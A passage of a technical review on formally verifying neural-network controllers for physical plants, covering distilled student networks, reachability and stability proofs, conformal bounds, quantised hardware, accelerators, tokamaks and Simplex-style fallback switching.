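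*Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) includes the difference in a reachability analysis. At each control step, the method computes the range of the student's output, widens it to allow for ρ, and passes the result to a tool that analyses the plant. The example is a car with adaptive cruise control when the car ahead brakes suddenly. The original controller has five layers of 20 neurons, the student has two layers of 5, and ρ is 1.02 in the units of the acceleration command. Computing the reachable set for 300 control steps took 12.4 seconds with the original network and 1.1 seconds with the student.

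However, they widen the range by only half of ρ on each side, while their definition allows the outputs to differ by as much as ρ. If the student always outputs 0 and the network always outputs 1, then ρ is 1 and the widened range runs from −0.5 to 0.5, which does not contain the network's output. As published, the computation therefore proves nothing about the original network. In their plots, the student's widened set does enclose the set they computed for the network, but checking this requires analysing the network directly. Widening by the full ρ would fix the argument but make the sets larger.

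### What the student saves if the network still needs a bound

The merged network contains the whole original network, so this approach does not help if the original is too large for the verification tool. But a direct analysis has to bound the original at each of the 300 steps, and again for every new starting set. With the student, an engineer bounds the original once and can reuse ρ for other starting sets, other specifications and even a modified plant, as long as the states stay in the region that the bound covers.

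In the cruise-control example, each run with the student saves about 11 seconds. Xiang and Shao do not say how long it took to compute ρ. If it took a minute, it would take six runs to make up that time.

However, the single bound has to hold over every state that any run might visit, and tools usually bound a network less tightly over a large region than over a small one. The largest difference between the two controllers in that region then widens the range at every step, even where they are nearly identical. ReachNN avoids this by fitting a new polynomial with its own error bound at each step, but it has to sample the original network every time.

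### Networks that imitate a predictive controller

A bound on the difference can also extend a proof about the teacher to the student. This is useful if the teacher is a model predictive controller, which engineers can prove stable but may be too slow to control fast hardware. A small student network then runs in its place.

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compute the largest difference between two such controllers. Mixed-integer programming is optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU unit with input z between a negative number l and a positive number r. They describe its output h with a variable β that is either 0 or 1:

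h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ r·β, h ≤ z − l·(1 − β).

These conditions make h equal to z when β is 1 and equal to zero when β is 0. For a linear plant and a quadratic cost, similar conditions describe the predictive controller, with one variable like β for each limit on its planned states and actions. A solver can then search the whole region for the state where the two controllers differ most.

Their case study is an electronic voltage converter with two state variables, current and voltage. They designed the teacher, a predictive controller, to tolerate any disturbance of up to 0.1 in the control input, then trained a network with two layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 of its decisions. The largest difference between the network's action and the teacher's was 0.073. The network's action therefore always equals the teacher's action plus a disturbance that the teacher can tolerate, so the teacher's guarantees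 apply to the network. It keeps the current and voltage within their limits and brings them into a small set around the target, where a simple linear law takes over.

The argument works because the teacher had a known tolerance before anyone trained the student. A network trained by reinforcement learning usually has no known tolerance. For a predictive controller without the built-in tolerance, the largest difference was 0.24, and Schwan and colleagues needed another kind of proof.

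### Why the error's slope matters near the target

A fixed bound on the difference between the student and the original network is not enough to prove that a system settles exactly at its target. In the one-variable example with u = −0.3x, a bound of 0.05 proves only that the state ends up within 0.25 of zero. To prove that it settles at zero, the difference has to shrink along with x. If the difference is never more than c·|x|, the next state is at most (0.8 + c)·|x| in size, so any c below 0.2 is enough.

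An earlier method by Fabiani and Goulart ensures this by limiting the Lipschitz constant of the error near the target, which is how steeply the difference between the two controllers can change. Schwan and colleagues tested the method on a simple plant with a position and a velocity, using students of many sizes. The larger students had errors below 0.167, which is enough to prove that the system gets close to its target. Proving that it settles there required an error below 0.001 and a Lipschitz constant below 0.044. None of the students had an error that small, and their Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude above the limit.

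But a steep error isn't necessarily harmful, because its effect also depends on its direction, which a Lipschitz constant doesn't measure. In the one-variable example, an error of −0.5x exceeds the slope limit of 0.2, yet it makes the next state 0.3x, so the system settles faster than before.

Schwan and colleagues therefore use the teacher's planned cost as a Lyapunov function and check directly that it falls at every step when the student is in control. This proved stability for most of the students, including some small ones for which the earlier method could not even show that the system gets close to its target. It failed for some students with a single layer of 8 to 12 neurons, which they attribute to chance in training. These proofs are about the student itself and no longer use the bound on the difference.

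Solving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, as is usual with integer programs. It also grows with how far ahead the predictive controller plans. The number of state variables affects solving time much less than it does in methods that divide the state space into boxes.

### Controllers that see images

None of these bounds is available for a controller that acts on camera images, because such a network has thousands of inputs and there are usually no equations for the image the camera will produce in a given state. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) replaces the guaranteed bound on the difference between the student and the original network with a statistical one.

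Their students are small networks that receive the true state, such as the pole's angle, instead of the image. To train them, they need a laboratory or simulator that records the state along with each image. They use the two-objective distillation of Fan and colleagues to keep the students' Lipschitz constants small, and compute the students' reachable sets with POLAR. Then they estimate how far the original controller might stray:

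1. Choose 60 random starts in a region of the state space.
2. From each start, run the original controller and the student separately, and record the largest gap between their trajectories at any step.
3. Sort the 60 gaps in ascending order and take the 58th.
4. Widen the student's reachable sets by this gap in every direction.

The choice of the 58th gap comes from conformal prediction. If a 61st start is drawn at random from the same region, its gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 61, so the chance that it is no larger than the 58th smallest of the other 60 is at least 58/61, or just over 95%. In general, for k samples and a failure rate α, the rank is (k + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up. At 95%, this requires at least 19 samples, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of samples.

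Geng and colleagues also tried a version that measures the gap between the two controllers' actions and widens the student's output range at every step. They tested both on a pendulum, mountain car and cart-pole, asking whether the system would be in a goal region after a fixed number of steps. To find out which starts were really safe, they divided the starting set into small cells, simulated ten runs from each, and counted a cell as safe if all ten succeeded. The table shows the share of safe cells that each method verified:

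| | Sampling only, no student | One student, trajectory gap | Several students, trajectory gap | One student, action gap | Several students, action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 46.6% | 79.4% | 6.0% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.2% | 72.1% | 10.5% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 72.3% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 72.4% |

The versions with several students used ten for mountain car and four for the other tasks, with each student covering a different part of the starting set. Using several students helped most on the pendulum, where a single student could not imitate the original well enough everywhere. It made no difference to the trajectory version on mountain car.

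The first column applies conformal prediction to the original controller alone, with the same number of samples, so any advantage over it comes from the students and their proofs. Using several students and trajectory gaps gave an advantage of 14 percentage points on the pendulum, 25 on mountain car and 8 on cart-pole. The action version did worse than plain sampling on the pendulum and mountain car because the widened output range enlarges the reachable set again at every step.

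The method verified less when Geng and colleagues disturbed the state before generating each image. At the higher of the two noise levels in their tables, the share verified using several students with trajectory gaps fell to 52.7% on the pendulum, 41.9% on mountain car and 62.5% on cart-pole.

### One random start or every start

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about one random start, but Geng and colleagues claim in their theorems that, with 95% probability, the widened sets contain the original controller's whole reachable tube. The tube is every state the controller can reach at any step from any start in the region. Their claim does not follow from that guarantee, and a simple example shows that it can be false.

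Suppose that the two controllers behave identically from 99% of the starts in a region. From the other 1%, the original turns the wrong way and ends up far outside the student's reachable sets. If at most two of the 60 samples fall in that 1%, which happens about 98% of the time, the 58th gap is zero and the sets are not widened. They then miss part of the tube, although the claim is that the widened sets contain all of it 95% of the time. The guarantee for one random start still holds, since the controllers behave identically from 99% of starts.

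The 95% in the weaker guarantee is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the sampling. For one particular set of 60 samples, the chance that the 58th gap covers at least 95% of the starts in the region is only about 58%. Using the largest of the 60 gaps instead would raise that chance to 95%, but it would also widen the sets, so fewer proofs would succeed.

The experiments also produced some false certificates. Geng and colleagues state in their final theorem that, with 95% probability, every start the method certifies is safe. On mountain car with ten students and trajectory gaps, 2.1% of the certified cells, roughly a hundred, were unsafe in simulation. When discussing the results, they instead treat 95% as the minimum share of certified cells that must be safe, and the method met that standard on all three tasks. This second reading allows some certified starts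 to be unsafe, which matters for a controller where one bad start could be disastrous.

Geng and colleagues suggest that a solver might one day compare the two networks exhaustively instead of by sampling. That would give a bound for every starting state, but the solver would need a mathematical description of how each state produces an image, and they designed their method to work without one.

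## Running the verified controller on real equipment

If the student drives the actuators, a proof about it does not depend on how closely it copied the teacher. But the proof still relies on assumptions that are only approximately true of a real machine: the measurements and the student's arithmetic are exact, its commands take effect on schedule, and the plant behaves as its equations predict.

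Errors with known bounds are fairly easy to include in the proof. Suppose a plant's next state is 1.1x + u and the controller is u = −0.3x. The sensor is wrong by up to 0.1, the actuator rounds the command by up to 0.01, and the plant's equation is off by up to 0.02 per step. The controller multiplies the sensor error by 0.3, so together the errors move the next state by at most 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.06. Since the loop shrinks x to 0.8x at each step, x ends up within 0.06 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.3 of zero. A proof with that much margin holds for the machine if the three bounds are right, which only measurements on the machine can establish.

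A delay is more troublesome because it changes the loop. Without a delay, u = −1.1x brings every state to zero in one step. If the command uses the measurement from one step earlier, the same controller makes x oscillate with an amplitude that grows by about 5% per step. With the gentler u = −0.3x, x still settles despite the delay. To cover a one-step delay, a proof has to include the previous measurement as an extra state variable.

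### A decision tree for heating and cooling

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, distilled a controller for a building's heating and cooling into a decision tree. Every 15 minutes, the controller chooses a setpoint, the temperature that the system should aim for. The original controller, called the teacher, uses a neural network trained on past data to predict the temperature under 1,000 random plans, then carries out the first command of the best one. Because the plans are random, the teacher can choose different setpoints in the same situation. In one situation, it had more than a 10% chance each of choosing 22 °C and 15 °C.

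To get consistent labels, An and colleagues ran the teacher repeatedly in each sampled state and kept its most frequent choice. They sampled states from historical records with a little added noise, whereas DAgger would sample them from the tree's own runs. The finished trees have 1,199 nodes for Pittsburgh and 3,291 for Tucson.

The verification program checks that each leaf's setpoint is below the current temperature when a zone is too hot and above it when the zone is too cold. To do this, it computes the box of states that the leaf covers and compares it with the setpoint. For example, if the comfort range starts at 20 °C, a leaf that covers 17 to 20 °C and sets the heating to 18 °C fails, because the heating would stay off at 19 °C. The program replaces a failing setpoint with the middle of the comfort range. It corrected 88 leaves in the Tucson tree and none in the Pittsburgh tree.

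As printed, the algorithm checks a leaf only if its whole box lies outside the comfort range. It would therefore skip a leaf that covers 19 to 21 °C, even though that leaf also applies at 19.5 °C, when the zone is too cold. Checking every leaf that overlaps the uncomfortable region would fix this.

This open-loop property shows that the command points in the right direction, but not that the heating is powerful enough to warm the zone. An and colleagues relied on sampling to check the building's response. The learned temperature model predicted that a comfortable zone would still be comfortable one step later in 94.6% of cases for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson. They argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking any number of steps. That is true if no state fails the check, but not if some do. If failures were independent, a 94.6% chance per step would give about an 11% chance of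 staying comfortable for ten hours.

All the control tests ran in EnergyPlus, a building simulator, and none in a real building. The simulated building had five zones, and each test covered one January. Compared with the building's default controller, the trees saved 149.6 kWh in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson, while the best earlier method saved 129.6 and 32.5 kWh.

The tree also chooses a setpoint in 0.19 milliseconds, over a thousand times as fast as the earlier learned controllers. Decisions are 15 minutes apart, so the extra speed doesn't affect the temperature, but it allows a cheaper processor.

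### A power inverter with 100 microseconds per decision

Speed matters much more for an inverter, which turns direct current into alternating current. *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distilled a controller for an inverter that needs a new command every 100 microseconds. The teacher has 13,442 parameters, and the two students have 2,687 and 487. The paper estimated the time per decision by dividing the number of arithmetic operations by the speed of a standard signal processor, which gave 33 microseconds for the teacher and 6.5 and 1.1 for the students. By this estimate, the teacher would also meet the deadline, but it would use a third of each cycle.

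The students learned from recordings of the teacher in control. Such recordings are mostly steady operation, so moments when the voltage error changed quickly counted ten times as much in training.

Yang and colleagues then tested the students on a kilowatt-scale inverter. The table shows the results when the load resistance dropped suddenly from 200 to 50 ohms. Distortion measures how far the waveform departs from a pure sine wave:

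| Controller | Voltage distortion | Current distortion | Steady-state error | Measured time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI (PID without the derivative term) | 0.77% | 5.41% | 0.19% | 2.8 µs |
| Predictive controller | 0.83% | 4.04% | 0.54% | 12.1 µs |
| Student, 2,687 parameters | 0.56% | 3.26% | 0.39% | 1.2 µs |
| Student, 487 parameters | 0.57% | 3.38% | 0.44% | 1.2 µs |

On the real inverter, the two student controllers produced the cleanest waveforms, and the PI controller had the smallest steady-state error. In simulation, the predictive controller had the cleanest waveform, with a distortion of only 0.18%, while every other controller was above 1%.

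The measured times don't show how fast the students would run on an embedded processor, because the networks ran in MATLAB on a separate computer during the tests. The times probably reflect software overhead more than arithmetic, because the larger student took as long as a student less than a fifth its size, and the much simpler PI controller took more than twice as long as either. The tests didn't check the 1.1 microseconds calculated for the signal processor.

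Yang and colleagues proved nothing about the closed loop. They added a penalty for any increase in an energy-like function V, which combines the squared voltage error with the squared change in current since the last step, but a penalty only makes increases rarer. This V would not work in a stability proof, because a change of load can make it rise whatever the controller does. Just after the change, the voltage can still be exact and the current unchanged, so V is zero even though the inverter is supplying the wrong current for the new load.

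However, a proof with a better V looks feasible. The smaller student has only 35 hidden units, and with a fixed target voltage its output depends on just four measurements. The equations used in training are linear if the load is a fixed resistor. This is well within the sizes that tools in the ARCH competition handle. Distilling for speed alone therefore produced a student that is probably small enough to verify, though the proof would also have to cover the computing delay, a range of loads, and components that differ from their nominal values.

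### Two or three bits per weight

Engineers can make a controller faster still by simplifying its arithmetic. In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) trained networks for a small field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for one task. Each weight has only 2 or 3 bits, so it can take four or eight values. They trained the networks by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and applied the rounding during training so that the weights adapted to it.

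In a second paper, Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, removed the weights altogether. They compare each measurement with 63 thresholds and feed the yes-or-no answers into two layers of small lookup tables. The number of ones in the final layer determines each action. The table gives median returns over ten training runs:

| Simulated robot | Bits per weight | Bits per input | Time per action, quantised network | Return, full precision | Return, quantised network | Return, lookup tables |
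|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2 | 3 | 2.3 µs | 5,600 | 4,700 | 5,700 |
| Half-cheetah | 3 | 8 | 243 µs | 11,500 | 10,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2 | 6 | 0.2 µs | 2,800 | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 3 | 4 | 15 µs | 6,200 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 3 | 162 µs | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

The lookup tables need only 0.02 to 0.03 microseconds per action. In the first paper, Kresse and Lampert say that the quantised networks match full precision, meaning that the average return is within one standard deviation. The medians, however, are 3% to 32% lower across all five tasks.

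Input precision usually limited performance more than weight precision. In the one-variable loop, a 3-bit sensor that reports x between −2 and 2 has eight levels 0.57 apart, so each reading can be wrong by up to 0.29. Under u = −0.3x, the proof can then guarantee only that x ends up within 0.43 of zero. Using 8 bits tightens that bound to 0.012.

If an engineer verifies a full-precision network and rounds the weights afterwards, the proof applies to a different controller from the one that runs. Verifying the rounded network avoids this, because integer arithmetic gives the same result in a solver and on the chip. A controller with few inputs might not need a solver. Four inputs of 8 bits each have 4.3 billion combinations, and a circuit that computes 100 million actions per second, as the lookup tables do, could test them all in 43 seconds. Such a test would answer any question about a single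 decision, but not questions about the closed loop.

But a fast circuit may be hard to verify. The chip evaluates about 2,000 lookup tables in parallel, while a solver may have to consider how their outputs combine. Rounding also makes the output jump between nearby states, which can split a reachable set as the thresholds in a decision tree do. Kresse and Lampert call networks of this kind promising for formal verification but don't verify any of theirs.

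Both papers test the controllers only on simulated robots. The circuits in the table also omit the scaling of sensor readings and the final conversion into commands, so a proof about the circuit alone would not cover those steps. Kresse and Lampert mention an earlier experiment on a real pendulum, in which other researchers rounded the weights after training. Rounding to four bits preserved most of the return, but rounding to three did not.

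### When the code differs from the formula

Ordinary processors use floating-point numbers and round after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the compiled controller adds a neuron's inputs in a different order from the verifier, it can produce a slightly different command.

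For a network with a modest Lipschitz constant, an engineer can bound this difference and treat it like any other small disturbance. A decision tree needs more care because, when a state lies almost exactly on a threshold, a difference in the last digit can select the neighbouring leaf, which may hold the opposite action. Checking both actions in a thin strip around each threshold would account for this case.

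The translation between code and formula can also be wrong. When Siboni and colleagues checked rolling-mill controllers, the solver analysed a program that behaved quite differently from the one that ran.

### Particle accelerators

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) finds that none of the accelerator deployments it reviews provides a formal safety guarantee. The deployments rely instead on penalties in the reward, ending an episode when the machine crosses a limit, or clipping the commands.

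The survey discusses distillation as a proposal. A student could be small enough to run on a fast chip and simple enough for operators to read, such as a formula that maps beam positions to magnet settings. Anzalone leaves open how faithful such a student would be in the nonlinear conditions where learned control outperforms classical control, and whether its explanations would still hold on the real machine.

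A simulation of the Large Hadron Collider shows why the first question matters. A controller adjusts 16 magnets to correct the frequencies at which the beam oscillates. The classical controller does this by inverting a linear model of how the beam responds to the magnets. When one magnet was stuck, it failed in every test, while a learned controller succeeded in a third of them. A linear student trained on normal operation would probably end up close to the classical controller. It could have a high fidelity score and still lose the learned controller's advantage when a magnet is stuck. To keep that advantage, the training data would have to include many states with stuck magnets, and the student would need a form that can represent what the learned controller does in them.

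At KARA, a storage ring in Karlsruhe, a small network with one hidden layer reads the last eight positions of the beam and responds in 2.8 microseconds to damp the beam's oscillations. Verification tools may well be able to handle a network of that size. Because the network learned on the real ring, training it did not require a model of the plant, but a proof would require one. Each update to the weights would also require a new proof.

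Researchers trained a controller for Fermilab's Booster accelerator on a simulator, which was a neural network fitted to operating data. They tested the controller on a chip in a laboratory but not in the working accelerator. A closed-loop proof based on that simulator would apply to the real accelerator only as far as the simulator matches it.

Accelerators also drift. At the AWAKE experiment at CERN, learned controllers tested weeks or months after training needed more steps to set up the beam, or failed to set it up. A proof can go out of date in the same way, because it describes the plant as it was when measured.

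### Plasma that the sensors cannot fully see

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. Its controller has to keep the plasma in the right position and shape, but no sensor measures the shape directly. Standard controllers first reconstruct the shape from magnetic measurements, which takes one or two milliseconds.

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained a network that skips this step to control the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. It takes raw, noisy signals from magnetic sensors and coils and sends commands to 18 coils every 0.25 milliseconds. The best controllers usually kept the plasma's boundary within about 1.2 cm of the target on average. They were less accurate near the X-point, where the magnetic boundary crosses itself, with a typical vertical error of 4 cm. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the limited precision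 mainly to differences between the simulator and the real plasma. The timing also differed, with the controller acting once per millisecond in training and four times as often on the machine.

The main obstacle to proving that the plasma's boundary stays near its target is that the sensors don't measure the plasma's full state. Plasmas with different temperatures and pressures respond differently, and the controller rarely has access to those quantities in real time. A proof would have to cover every hidden state consistent with the sensor readings. It would also need a tractable version of the equations that the simulator solves numerically at each step. The network is already small, with layer sizes of 132, 256 and 18, and replacing it with a decision tree would solve neither problem.

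Vertical position is a simpler target. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a network with four hidden layers of 256 units. In its basic form, the network maps the plasma's height to a single coil voltage. This function can be plotted as a curve, and a short table could replace the network almost exactly.

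The plasma is much harder to model than the controller. The full model has 386 state variables, and Xing and colleagues update its equations every 10 milliseconds because the plasma keeps changing. For one discharge, a simulation with the standard controller tended to lose control, whereas the real plasma only oscillated. The simulation matched the experiment better after the team added measurement noise and multiplied the model's position signal by 2.3.

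They also show that a guarantee can fail to carry over to a more realistic model. They designed a linear quadratic regulator for a linear model with two state variables, which it is guaranteed to stabilise. In the detailed simulation, with noise and a measurement delay of ten control steps, the regulator never settled within 5 mm of its target. After they added an integral term, it settled in 79 milliseconds.

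On the real tokamak, the learned controller kept the plasma stable during its control periods in more than ten discharges. In the seven discharges analysed in detail, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, similar to the standard PID controller's, and it used less voltage. In one discharge, tracking visibly worsened when the plasma current began to fall, because the plasma no longer behaved as it had in training. Neither tokamak team distilled its network or proved anything about the closed loop.

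### Switching to a verified controller

An engineer can also use the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified network acts most of the time and a verified controller serves as a backup. A monitor checks the state at every step and switches to the verified controller before the machine reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe. The shield by Zhu and colleagues is a variant that checks each action before allowing it.

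The safety proof then covers the verified controller and the switching rule, so the network can be any size, and engineers can retrain it without a new proof. A distilled student could serve as the verified controller. It wouldn't need to perform as well as its teacher, because it would act only in an emergency.

The main drawback is that the monitor has to intervene early. Suppose the plant's next state is again 1.1x + u, the actuator can add or subtract at most 0.5 per step, and states beyond 4 in either direction are unsafe. The verified controller is u = −0.3x, cut off at the actuator's limit. From x = 4, it brings the state to 4.4 − 0.5 = 3.9, so it keeps the system safe if the starting state is between −4 and 4.

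If the monitor assumes that the network might push outwards with full force, it has to switch once x exceeds 3.18, since 1.1 × 3.18 + 0.5 is about 4. If the switch takes effect one step late, the limit falls to 2.44. A sensor error of up to 0.1 lowers it to 2.34, so the network can use only 58% of the safe range. If each of four state variables were limited to the same share, 12% of the volume would remain. A bound on what the network can do would allow a later switch, but computing that bound requires verifying part of the network.

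The monitor also needs the current state as an input. On DIII-D, it would probably have to reconstruct the plasma's shape, which is the slow step the network was designed to avoid. The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it does so as soon as the state is back inside the limit, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. The machine stays safe, because each handover happens inside the proven region, but it may never settle. Waiting until the state is well inside the limit reduces the alternation but keeps the slower controller running for longer.

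Both tokamak experiments could return control to the standard system, but neither used a Simplex architecture. On EXL-50U, the learned controller ran for a fixed period, then the standard controller took over. The schedule had no provision for switching earlier if tracking got worse. The standard controller is not a proven fallback either. Of 251 earlier discharges on the same machine, 38% ended in a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical displacement accounted for 77% of the identified causes.
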